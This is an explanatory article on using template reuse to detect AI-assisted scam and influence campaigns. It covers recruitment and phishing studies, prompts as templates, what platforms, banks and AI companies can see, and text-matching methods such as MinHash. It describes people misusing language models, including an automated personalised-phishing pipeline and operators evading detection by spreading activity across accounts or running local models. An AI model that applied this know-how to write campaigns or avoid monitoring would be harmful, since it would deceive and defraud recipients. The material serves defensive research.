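# Template reuse as a signal for detecting AI-enabled influence and fraud campaigns

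## What template reuse is, and why defenders look at groups

Template reuse means producing many messages, web pages or accounts from one pattern and changing only a few details each time. People who run scams and covert influence operations work this way because writing every item from scratch takes time. Generative AI has made individual items harder to fault, since a fraudulent message can now be fluent and polite in almost any language. Defenders (platform security teams, phone companies, researchers, police) therefore look for shared patterns as well as individual bad messages. When many items that should be unrelated follow the same pattern, the resemblance is evidence of a common origin, even if each item would pass inspection by itself.

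*Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026), for example, examines a recruitment scam using 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers, collected between April 2025 and January 2026, mostly from sites where the public reports scams. The sender typically poses as a recruiter for a well-known company, claims to have found the recipient's profile on a job site, and offers easy remote work for a few hundred dollars a day. Anyone who replies gets a "trainer" on Telegram or WhatsApp, an account on a website that imitates a real business, and simple tasks such as rating products. The site displays growing earnings, but the victim must deposit cryptocurrency to withdraw them. The scammers return small deposits with a profit, then keep the last, large one. The wallets the researchers traced had received about $12.3 million.

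Pitumpe and Rahmati then removed common words, personal names and company names from the opening messages and compared what remained. In the largest group, 600 messages were identical. Four other scripts appeared 318, 220, 151 and 103 times. Across the collection, the recruiters went by Jasmine Martine, Judy or Maya and claimed to hire for Target, Amazon or Costco. The repetition continued after the first contact. One line confirming the victim's "training code" appeared in 113 conversations, and 42 of 218 scam websites had the same homepage design. A separate study of scam messages from Reddit, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), lists a similar script among its most common, a part-time job offer to someone whose résumé several online recruitment agencies have supposedly recommended.

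An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the scam or influence effort, however many accounts it uses. A *campaign* is the set of messages, pages or accounts that one operator runs for one purpose. A *template* is anything an operator reuses to produce many items. The templates in this case are a homepage design and a script with blanks for name and brand, but a template can also be an account set-up or a prompt to a language model. *Packaging* is whatever surrounds the message, such as website code, images, profile layout, domains and payment details.

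An *account fingerprint* is the set of traits that reveal how someone made and ran an account: device, network, creation time and naming pattern. Platforms can see these traits, but outside researchers seldom do. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that had lain dormant and so had little or no content to judge. Scripts had created the accounts in bursts, and the Hindi names included unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants.

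A *cluster* is a group of items or accounts that resemble one another more than a chosen threshold. Similarity alone doesn't establish who was responsible, so a cluster may not correspond to a single campaign. The 600 identical job offers form a cluster, but they could be the work of one gang or of several that copied or bought the same script. Pitumpe and Rahmati faced this ambiguity when they found twelve scam sites at a single internet address. They concluded that either the same people ran all twelve or fraudsters in general find the hosting company lenient.

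One campaign can also be spread over several clusters. The review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) distinguishes campaigns that send one template to many numbers from campaigns that use several templates on related themes, such as tax refunds or parcel deliveries, for different audiences. It also describes one-off messages that match no others. Methods that look for groups cannot detect these messages.

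### Four questions that people run together

Discussions of AI-enabled abuse often treat an answer to one of four questions as an answer to all of them: whether a text is AI-written, whether it is harmful, whether several items share a source, and who that source is.

Knowing whether a machine wrote a text does little to show whether it is part of a campaign. Meta identified some form of generative AI in every coordinated influence network it described in its August 2026 report, but many honest people write with the same tools. The 600 job offers would be just as suspicious if a person had typed the original. Pitumpe and Rahmati ran 25 of the scammers' profile pictures through a detector of AI images, which flagged three. They traced the rest to the social media profiles of real people, so a search for synthetic faces would have missed most of these personas.

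A single message often shows no sign of harm. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that the company acted on behaviour because most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech from authentic users (Gleicher, 2019, *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*). Similarly, nothing in the wording of the job offer hurts anyone, and the theft happens weeks later on a website.

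Template reuse is mainly evidence that items share a source. The evidence is stronger when independent people are less likely to write the same thing. Two strangers may well text "are we still meeting for dinner?" on the same evening, but they will not independently compose the same paragraph about a flexible remote role. A shared source does not prove wrongdoing, because honest senders also use templates, such as newsletters, petition texts and real recruiters' form letters. The job scam is odd because the same text comes from supposed employees of competing companies, which would not happen with a genuine recruiter's form letter.

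Similarity between posts is not enough to identify who is behind them. Meta removed a gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages whose accounts appeared to come from many countries. Investigators found that a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them, and linked the core of the network to individuals in Nigeria. Similar posts alone could not have established that link. More than one group may also be involved. Meta thinks one group probably builds accounts like the 575,000 dormant ones and another uses them, though it could not rule out one operator doing both. If the groups are separate, a shared trait may identify a supplier with many customers.

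### Why judging one message at a time fails

An *item-level detector* judges one message, page or account alone. It usually gives each item a score, and the defender picks a threshold above which to act. *Organic* items are those that come from people or outlets acting independently of the campaign in question. Three measures describe how well the detector does:

- *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random campaign item above a random organic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.
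- The *false positive rate* is the share of organic items that the detector wrongly flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really belong to a campaign.

Precision depends on how rare campaigns are, but recall and the false positive rate do not. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of organic messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
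|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Organic | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of 10,790 flagged messages, 800 belong to campaigns, so precision is about 7%. In general, precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of messages that belong to campaigns, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. The detector in the example would normally have an AUC of about 0.9 or better, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Even 50% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.08%, over twelve times lower than in the example.

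Judging messages in groups can improve precision, though not automatically. Suppose the defender sorts the million messages by wording into groups of 50, so that the campaign fills 20 groups and organic messages fill 19,980, and flags a group only if the detector fires on at least ten of its messages. If the detector's mistakes were independent, an organic group would have less than a one in ten billion chance of reaching ten false flags, while a campaign group would average 40 true ones, so precision would be nearly perfect.

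The detector's errors within a group are not independent, because messages are grouped for being alike. If it misclassifies one copy of a real employer's form letter, it will misclassify all 50. In the worst case, every message in a group gets the same result, so scoring all 50 adds no information beyond scoring one. The detector then flags 16 of the 20 campaign groups and about 200 organic ones, and precision falls back to 7%.

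So defenders have to look to the group for evidence that no single message contains, and the obvious candidate is the resemblance between messages. A million messages form about 500 billion pairs. Suppose a comparison finds every true pair and wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million. It produces about 500,000 false matches, roughly as many as the 499,500 true pairs in a campaign of 1,000 messages that all use one template. Any single match is then about as likely to be false as true. But the false matches are scattered, averaging one per message, while each campaign message matches 999 others, so the campaign stands out clearly as a cluster.

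Independent accounts also produce dense clusters of similar text when they share headlines, jokes, slogans or form letters. Researchers who study coordination therefore need statistical tests of how much resemblance to expect among such accounts. Mistakes also do more harm at the group level, because a wrong decision about a group of 50 affects 50 innocent senders at once.

### From botnet spam to "coordinated inauthentic behaviour"

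Email defenders reached this idea first. From about 2004, spammers sent most of their mail through botnets, networks of thousands of hijacked computers, so no single sender was worth blocking. To get past filters that looked for fixed text, they sent templates to the hijacked machines, and each machine filled in the blanks differently. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) modelled such a template as a combination of fixed wording, random characters, and phrases drawn from a list, which they called a dictionary.

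Their system recovered the template from the messages alone. The researchers ran captured bots in a sealed environment and collected the messages the bots tried to send. The software found strings of at least six characters that appeared in every message in the same order. It then classified each gap between those strings as random characters or a choice from a list, and wrote a search pattern covering all the variants it had inferred. On Storm botnet spam containing web links, patterns built from 1,000 samples caught every message in the test set. Patterns built from 50 samples missed nothing for 99% of the templates, and those built from ten missed 14% on average. False alarms on legitimate mail were at or near zero.

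The method assumed that a campaign uses few templates at any one time. That was a safe assumption in 2008, when the same research group had seen nine templates generate almost 350 million messages. Defenders also need more examples when a template contains less fixed text. The method did worst on stock-tip spam, which was short, carried no links and consisted entirely of choices from large lists. With 50 samples, the system could build a usable pattern for only 43% of those templates, although 1,000 samples were enough for nearly all.

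On social media, defenders came to focus on accounts. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek) traces the platforms' new policies to public and regulatory pressure after the revelations of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. On 31 July 2018 Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts under its ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (Gleicher, 2018, *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook*). The company soon explained that the term meant groups of accounts or Pages working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Its concern extended beyond politics, and Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, wrote that most of the inauthentic activity on the site was spam, usually motivated by money.

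The definition has changed several times since. In October 2019 Facebook required that fake accounts be "central to the operation". A later version also required that operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy has dropped that condition. It requires false identities at the centre of the operation and adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, so a fraud ring could qualify as easily as a propaganda office.

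Other platforms use different definitions. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) compares them and gives two cases that are hard to classify. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. The second case is Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, which Google and Twitter removed as an influence or information operation but Reddit declined to call a breach of its rules.

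Critics object to the concept of coordinated inauthentic behaviour as well as to its boundaries. The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in Slate that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that deciding what counts requires a value judgement (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?*, 2020). Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as separate dimensions. For example, Arab Spring protesters hid their names from the police and meant no harm, while some hate groups organise openly under their own names. A research digest on the site of Fabio Giglietto, who studies coordinated link sharing, summarises two further criticisms from 2025 (*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*). Thiele argues that "inauthenticity" confuses deception with the manipulative intent that does the damage, and that the term fits badly on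 platforms where everyone uses a pseudonym. Hurcombe argues that the term lets Meta deflect attention from its own design.

A defender can ask whether 600 messages have one author without settling these disputes about which groups deserve punishment. The harder, technical question is whether template reuse remains a useful signal when a language model can word every message differently at almost no cost. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that researchers have mostly developed and validated coordination detectors on campaigns that reuse identical links, hashtags or text. The job scammers of 2025 were still pasting the same paragraph hundreds of times, though language models were freely available, so plenty of operators evidently do not bother to reword. But Pitumpe and Rahmati found that repetition by looking for identical text, so their search would have missed a gang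 that had a model rewrite every offer.

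## Choosing what to compare: what operators must repeat and who can see it

Pitumpe and Rahmati found 600 copies of one job offer because the scammers never changed its wording. An operator who changes the wording still has to repeat other things, such as the code for scam websites, phone numbers for fake accounts and payment destinations. Defenders grouping items into campaigns have to choose among these features. A useful feature is hard for the operator to change, rare among organic users and visible to the defender.

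Security researchers have long ranked evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change. In *Die Free or Live Hard?*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011) assessed how well 24 features for detecting Twitter spammers would survive attempts to evade them. *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), published by the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, applies the same idea to hacking. Attackers can easily switch to a new domain name. The traces an attack leaves on a network or computer are harder to change, although some attack software lets its users adjust them. Tools and working methods are the hardest to change.

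For scams and influence campaigns, the main features compare as follows.

| Feature | Cost to the operator of varying it | How often organic sources share it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Almost nothing with a language model | Rarely for a whole paragraph; often for greetings, slogans and form letters | Recipients, the service that carries the message, researchers if it is public or reported |
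| Meaning | Low for the cover story, higher for the scheme behind it | Often: real shops send invoices, and real people complain about electricity prices | Same as wording |
| Requested action | High, because the operator's income depends on it | Very often | Same as wording, unless an image or attachment holds the request |
| Page code | Low to moderate; many operators copy or buy a finished page | Often, through site builders and public code libraries | Anyone who loads the page while it is up |
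| Images | Low | Often for brand logos; rarely for a specially made picture | Anyone who receives or sees them |
| Domain | A registration fee | Rarely, unless the operator uses a hacked site or a shared host | Recipients, email providers, researchers |
| Payment destination | Almost nothing for a cryptocurrency address; more for a bank account | Rarely | Victims, the banks involved, and anyone at all for most cryptocurrencies |
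| Account creation | Cents for a phone verification; more for separate devices and networks | Sometimes: households and offices share connections | The platform; outsiders see little beyond names and dates |
| Posting times | Low with scheduling software, though office hours can show through | Often, when news breaks | Anyone, for public posts |
| Prompts and generation scripts | Low to reword, moderate to redesign | Often for requests to translate or edit; rarely for detailed campaign instructions | The AI company, or nobody if the operator runs the model privately |

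No feature does well on all three criteria. Features that every fraudster needs are hard to drop, but they are common for the same reason. Something unique to one operator, such as a cryptocurrency address, may be easy to replace. Some of the best evidence, such as which devices are behind a set of accounts, is held by a single company.

Firm prices are available for only a few of these features. For account creation, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge to pass the text-message check that most sites require for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the worldwide average was about $0.10 per account on X or Instagram. Across platforms, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. Cheap verifications also fail more often. When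 the researchers tried to open fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%, largely because many platforms recognise and block virtual phone numbers. Physical SIM cards work more reliably, and vendors reuse each one on hundreds of sites. Accounts on many sites may therefore trace back to one card, though no single platform would see all of them.

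### What 2.9 million phishing emails have in common

*SoK*, a survey of research on machine-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), divides a typical message into a cover story, a requested action, pressure, and a link or other means of taking that action. A language model can write a new story and new pressure for every recipient. The action and the means depend on how the operator makes money, so they can stay the same across messages. An extortionist can word the threat in many ways, but every version needs a wallet that the extortionist controls. A gang that employs people to answer phones needs emails that get recipients to call.

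*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) measured how much real phishing emails vary in story and requested action. Park, Lee and colleagues obtained 3.79 million phishing emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, had reported between June 2025 and June 2026. They removed exact duplicates and incomplete emails, which left 2.9 million, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label each one by theme, requested action and impersonated organisation.

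To check GPT-5.1's labels, two security researchers independently classified 1,000 random emails and discussed their disagreements. Measured against their labels, GPT-5.1 had F1 scores of 0.988 for theme and 0.990 for action. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.0. With rare and common categories weighted equally, the scores were 0.967 and 0.971. The comparison used only labels on which both researchers agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest emails. Accuracy on the full collection may therefore be a little lower, but it would have to be far lower to change the main result.

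The emails' themes varied widely, but the actions they requested varied much less. Promotions were the most common theme at 21.3%, followed by invoices (16.2%), account warnings (12.9%) and romance (11.9%). Most emails (73.0%) asked the reader to follow a link. Another 13.6% asked for a phone call or a message on a service such as WhatsApp, and 0.4% asked only for a cryptocurrency payment.

An action this common cannot identify a campaign by itself. Suppose each campaign sticks to one action, and a share *q* of all emails ask for it. Two emails from the same campaign both ask for it with probability *q*, and two unrelated emails do so with probability *q*². A match therefore multiplies the odds that the two belong together by 1/*q*, which for following a link is 1/0.73, or about 1.4. In the earlier example of a million messages containing a campaign of 1,000, the odds that a random pair belonged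 to the campaign were about one in a million, and a shared request to click would raise them to 1.4 in a million. Even a shared demand for cryptocurrency would multiply them by only about 250, to about one in 4,000. Legitimate mail weakens the signal further, because shops, banks and newsletters also routinely ask people to click on links.

Matching emails on a second feature adds less evidence that they share an operator when the two features tend to occur together. Invoices make up 16.2% of the emails and requests to call or chat make up 13.6%, so if the two were unrelated, about 2.2% of emails would have both. But 59% of the invoice emails ask for a call or chat, which comes to 9.6% of the whole collection. A defender who multiplied the two shares would overstate the evidence more than fourfold. Park and colleagues suggest that filters look for such combinations, which is sensible for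 recognising a type of fraud but won't separate one gang from another when they all use the same scheme.

The requested action can outlast the wording by years. Park and colleagues also labelled an older public collection, the Nazario corpus, for 2015 to 2025. Each year, between 90.2% and 98.7% of the account warnings asked for a click, while the vocabulary moved from "mailbox" and "server" to "cloud", "photos" and "storage". In invoice scams the action did change, with requests to call or chat rising from 6.7% of emails in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Park and colleagues did not group the emails into campaigns, so these figures cannot show how long any one operator kept an action while rewriting the text.

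Comparing where the requested action leads is more informative. Among the emails that asked only for cryptocurrency, 7,606 contained a valid wallet address, but they used only 2,539 different addresses. The 438 addresses that appeared in more than one email accounted for 75.3% of all appearances, and one address appeared in 465 distinct emails. Strangers have no reason to collect money in each other's wallets, so those 465 emails very probably had one beneficiary. They may not have been reworded much, since the collection includes extortion subject lines that differ only in punctuation.

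Some operators do change the destination. Most emails demanding Litecoin had a unique payment address, and the PDF attachments contained 44,344 different phone numbers. The ten most common numbers appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had a phone number.

Defenders can also check who an email claims to be from, because an operator impersonating a company has to name it and usually has to write from a domain the company does not own. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) identifies the claimed sender, looks up that sender's official domains, and raises an alarm if the email came from another domain and asks the reader to do something. It caught 86.4% of 14,672 emails that a language model had tailored to individual people, with a false positive rate of 0.81%. At these rates, if one message in a thousand were phishing, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

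The detector misses attackers who have taken over a genuine account, and emails that claim no identity, such as one that says only "Hi, are you available?". It also classifies each email separately, so it can flag a thousand rewritten emails without showing that any two came from the same operator.

### The prompt as the template

The spammers Pitsillidis and colleagues studied filled in blanks in fixed wording, so the researchers could recover the template from strings that appeared in every message. When an operator uses a language model, the template is the instructions. The model writes each message from them, and the finished texts may not have a sentence in common. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes criminals also using models to write code and make images, so the packaging may not share any fixed parts either.

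OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators later found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts, one with over 600,000 followers and another with 827. None of the accounts had any declared connection to Rybar, and someone reading the six posts would have had little reason to connect them, but OpenAI could see that they came from the same prompt.

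The wording can differ even when the recipient is the same. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had language models write several emails to the same person from that person's social media posts, then compared the emails by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The average for each of five models was between 0.20 and 0.23. Two unrelated emails in English would also share some words, such as "the" and "your", so the common origin accounts for only part of that overlap.

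In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline, a series of prompts and scripts that runs by itself, and tried it on about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. It searched the web for each email address and downloaded the top five results. One model picked out the facts about the person and wrote a short profile, and another chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. Each email cost about $0.03. Personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, against 3.9% for generic ones.

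A defender comparing the texts would find little repetition, but the sequence of steps was the same for every victim. Czybik and colleagues assume that an attacker would also reuse sending domains across victims to avoid registering too many.

A prompt leaves marks on its output, though they are looser than fixed wording. In *OpenAI's PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US (2026)*, operators who were probably in China asked for set quantities of short comments in a colloquial tone. They also asked for political cartoons that showed Donald Trump and left out Xi Jinping. The comments would be similar in length and tone, and the cartoons would all leave out Xi. Many genuine posts are also short and colloquial, so these marks are informative only across many items.

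Machine-written code can carry similar marks. In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign whose attachment was disguised as a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain working code. Its function names each combined a descriptive phrase with random characters, as in "processBusinessMetricsf43e08". Searching for that pattern might find related files that a search for the exact name would miss. According to Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025), verbose names, redundant logic and generic comments suggested that a language model had written the code. That conclusion came largely from Microsoft's own AI assistant. Honest programmers who use the same models will also produce similar code.

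### What each defender can see

A romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia used ChatGPT, paid social media adverts, Telegram conversations, and bank transfers or digital wallets. Each company involved held only part of the evidence.

An AI company sees the instructions operators give its model, which can reveal links between items that look separate in public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian influence campaign in which one operator generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland, Türkiye and the United States. Some operators also paste in their staff instructions and progress reports.

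The company sees much less of what happens afterwards. OpenAI could not establish how the Rybar user's texts reached the accounts that posted them. It also could not confirm the Cambodian scammers' own figures, which implied hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. Many prompts cannot be identified as abuse by themselves, because translating a text or building a website is ordinary work. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, puts such requests in a "gray zone" where only the context separates abuse from innocent use.

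A social media platform can see the devices, connections and sign-up details behind its accounts, whatever model wrote the posts. Operators know this, and one of the Chinese groups had uploaded a plan to ChatGPT that called for using backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Outsiders see less of this evidence. OpenAI's investigators, for example, could see that a set of X accounts were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of one another.

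An email provider can see how messages are sent. In the SVG campaign, the attackers used a small business's hijacked account, addressed each email to the sender and hid the real recipients in the BCC field. The attachment led to a domain already linked to phishing. Microsoft argues that an attacker's use of AI largely doesn't change such signals. That is plausible, since rewording an email does not change its route, but Microsoft sells the filter that caught the campaign, and its evidence is this one small campaign.

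Delivery data can also help define the extent of a campaign. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes 4,500 ChatGPT-themed emails, 97% of them sent to South Africa, which the company linked to a larger campaign through similar themes and infrastructure. But a provider sees only the mail that passes through its own systems, and often can't see what happens to the victim after the click.

A bank sees who paid whom, when and how much. If a dozen unconnected customers start paying one newly opened account, that account links them even if the scammers wrote to each one differently. But the bank cannot see the conversation that led to the payment, and a transfer to a fraudster can look like an ordinary payment.

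Outside researchers have public data and what victims report. They can trace most cryptocurrency payments without anyone's permission, and Park and colleagues found that 215 of their 2,539 wallet addresses had received money, worth about $415,000 at the time. They could not trace payments in Monero, a currency designed to hide them, and they cannot see bank transfers. Their emails came from people who noticed the fraud and reported it, which probably leaves out many of the most convincing ones. But researchers can compare several platforms at once, which each platform's own staff may find harder.

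Defenders can combine these partial views. OpenAI's investigation of a pro-Russian operation in Africa began with a lead from Meta, and OpenAI's staff found the Rybar tweets by searching public posts for text that ChatGPT had produced. Operators can also avoid an AI company's monitoring by running a model on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did. In October 2025 a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, which OpenAI learned only because the user returned later that month with a progress report to polish. Other reports from the same user mentioned locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

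## Matching scripts, from identical text to shared meaning

Wording is a sensible place to start because many defenders can see it, although operators can change it with almost no effort. The defender cleans the texts, masks details that change from one victim to the next, measures how similar the texts are, and groups the ones that match.

### Cleaning and masking

Cleaning, or normalisation, removes differences that have nothing to do with the script, such as capital letters, extra spaces and foreign characters that look like Latin ones. With email, the defender also has to work out which text the recipient saw. Phishing emails routinely contain invisible text that helps them evade filters, so Park and colleagues deleted everything that the email's code marked as hidden before they analysed the text. They also found that emails with a PDF attached had much shorter bodies, because the story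 was in the PDF instead. A program that compares only the bodies of such emails has little text to compare.

Matching is also harder when the text comes from screenshots, because misread letters make copies of one message look different. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* used software to extract 175,430 message exchanges from images that people had posted on Reddit. Two of the researchers each checked 100 images and put the accuracy above 85%. To reduce the effect of misread letters, the team ran a spellchecker, reduced words to their dictionary forms and dropped very common words. These steps also remove evidence, because the spellchecker erases shared misspellings, which are a better sign of a common source than shared correct words.

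Masking replaces the details that a sender fills in for each victim with neutral labels. A similar step revealed the 600 identical job offers that Pitumpe and Rahmati found. Here is an invented pair of messages:

> Hi Anna, your Evri parcel is on hold. Please pay the £1.99 fee today at evri-fee.example/a7 or it will be returned.

> Hi Omar, your DHL parcel is on hold. Please pay the £2.45 fee now at dhl-pay.example/k3 or it will be returned.

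One way to compare them is to list every run of three consecutive words. Each message has 21 words, counting an amount or a link as one word, and therefore 19 runs ("hi anna your", "anna your evri" and so on). The messages share eight runs, such as "parcel is on", and have 30 distinct runs in total. Their Jaccard similarity, computed on runs instead of single words, is 8/30, or 0.27.

After masking, both messages read "hi NAME your BRAND parcel is on hold please pay the AMOUNT fee [today/now] at LINK or it will be returned". Only the choice of "today" or "now" differs, so the three runs containing that word don't match. The other 16 do, out of 22 different runs across the two messages, which raises the similarity to 0.73.

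Masking also raises the similarity scores of honest messages. The genuine notice "Hi Ben, your UPS parcel is on its way. Track it at ups.example/t9." has a similarity of 0.03 to the first scam message before masking and 0.20 afterwards, because the greetings now match. A threshold that works on raw text may therefore be too low for masked text. The defender should also store the details that masking removes separately, since two messages with the same link may be connected even if their wording differs.

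### Four levels of matching

The strictest test accepts only identical texts. In one pass through the collection, a program computes a hash of each text, a short code calculated from all its characters, and counts how often each code occurs. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, used reports that customers of a British mobile network sent to its number for suspicious texts between March and July 2024. The 1,202,859 reports contained only 530,555 different texts. All of them had got past the network's filters, which include systems that fingerprint known scam messages, so exact repetition is probably more common in scam traffic as a whole.

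Exact matching almost never links long texts from unrelated authors, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. It fails on the invented pair even after masking, because one message has "today" and the other has "now".

Near-duplicate matching tolerates small edits by comparing runs of words or characters, as in the worked example. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman call these runs shingles in *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter. They advise making runs long enough that any particular one is unlikely to appear in a given text. They suggest five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles. Longer runs produce fewer accidental matches but break more easily. If a quarter of the words in a long text change at random, a three-word run has a 42% chance (0.75³) of surviving, and the Jaccard similarity of the old and new versions falls to about 0.27.

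*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* suggests an older technique, the Ratcliff algorithm, for text-message campaigns that use a single template. The algorithm finds the longest stretch of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search in the text on either side of it. The similarity score is twice the total length of the shared stretches, divided by the combined length of the two texts.

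Weighted word overlap ignores word order and gives more credit for sharing rare words. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. The program then compares two texts by calculating the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. The cosine is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no words in common. Suppose that, of a million messages, 600,000 contain "the" and 500 contain "depot". One occurrence of "the" has a weight of about 0.5, and one of "depot" about 7.6. The calculation multiplies the two texts' weights for each shared word, so sharing "depot" adds over 200 times as much to the score as sharing "the".

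This test catches scripts whose sentences an operator has shuffled, but it treats "fee" and "charge" as unrelated words. It can also confuse messages that use the same words with opposite meanings. Park and colleagues give the example of "I give you money" and "you give me money", which word-counting methods treat as equivalent. The two sentences differ only in "I" and "me", and reducing words to their dictionary forms can erase that difference.

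Semantic matching uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then compares the embeddings, often by cosine similarity. Suppose the parcel scammers also sent "We tried to deliver your package but a small charge is outstanding. Settle it here and we will try again." This version shares no three-word sequence with either of the others, but its embedding would probably be close to theirs. A genuine notice about unpaid customs duty and a rival gang's parcel scam would probably have embeddings close to theirs too.

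Some embedding models also place translations close together, which comparing words cannot do. *Clues in Tweets* (2022), which examined text-message spam reported on Twitter, found messages in different languages in 53 of 280 campaigns. In one campaign, the German version was reported a week before the Spanish one. The researchers could connect the two because they grouped messages by shared web address.

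| Level | Catches | Misses | Unrelated texts it tends to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Copies, and filled-in templates after masking | Any other edit | Stock phrases, shared form letters |
| Near-duplicate match | Templates with a few changed words or added sentences | Heavy rewording | Texts that quote the same source or use the same standard notice |
| Weighted word overlap | Reordered sentences with the same vocabulary | Synonyms, translations | Texts on one narrow subject |
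| Semantic similarity | Paraphrases, and sometimes translations | Scripts with a new cover story | Any texts that make the same point |

### Comparing millions of texts

A collection of a million texts contains half a trillion pairs. Leskovec (2025) calculates in slides for a Stanford course that testing them all at a million pairs a second would take five days, and that ten million texts would take more than a year. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so faster computers help less than one might expect. Merging exact copies first makes the collection smaller, and two further techniques then pick out the pairs worth comparing.

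The first, MinHash, replaces each text's list of runs with a short signature. The program puts all possible runs in a random order and records, for each text, whichever of its runs comes first. Two texts get the same entry if both contain the run that comes first among all the runs in either text, and different entries otherwise. Each of those runs is equally likely to come first, so the chance of the same entry is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined, which is the Jaccard similarity. For the masked parcel messages it is 16 in 22. The program repeats this with, say, 100 random orders, and the share of matching entries in two signatures estimates the similarity of the texts. Shuffling millions of runs would be slow, so in practice hash functions imitate the random orders.

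Signatures make each comparison quicker, but comparing every pair would still take half a trillion comparisons. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* entries and sorts the texts into buckets by the contents of each band. Two texts that match on at least one whole band share a bucket and become candidates for a proper comparison.

Suppose two texts have similarity *s*. They agree on one entry with probability *s* and on all the entries in a band with probability *s*^*r*. They fail to match on a given band with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and on every band with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

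1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of five entries, the formula gives these values:

| Similarity of the pair | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of becoming a candidate | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.186 | 0.470 | 0.802 | 0.975 | 0.9996 |

Masking would raise the chance that the two parcel messages become a candidate pair, and are therefore compared, from about 3% to 99%.

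The probability rises most steeply near (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is 0.55 here. The defender chooses *b* and *r* to put that point near the similarity that should count as a match. With a lower value, the defender misses fewer true pairs but has to compare more unrelated ones. If unrelated texts typically had a similarity of 0.05, these settings would pass about three million of the half-trillion pairs, or one in 160,000.

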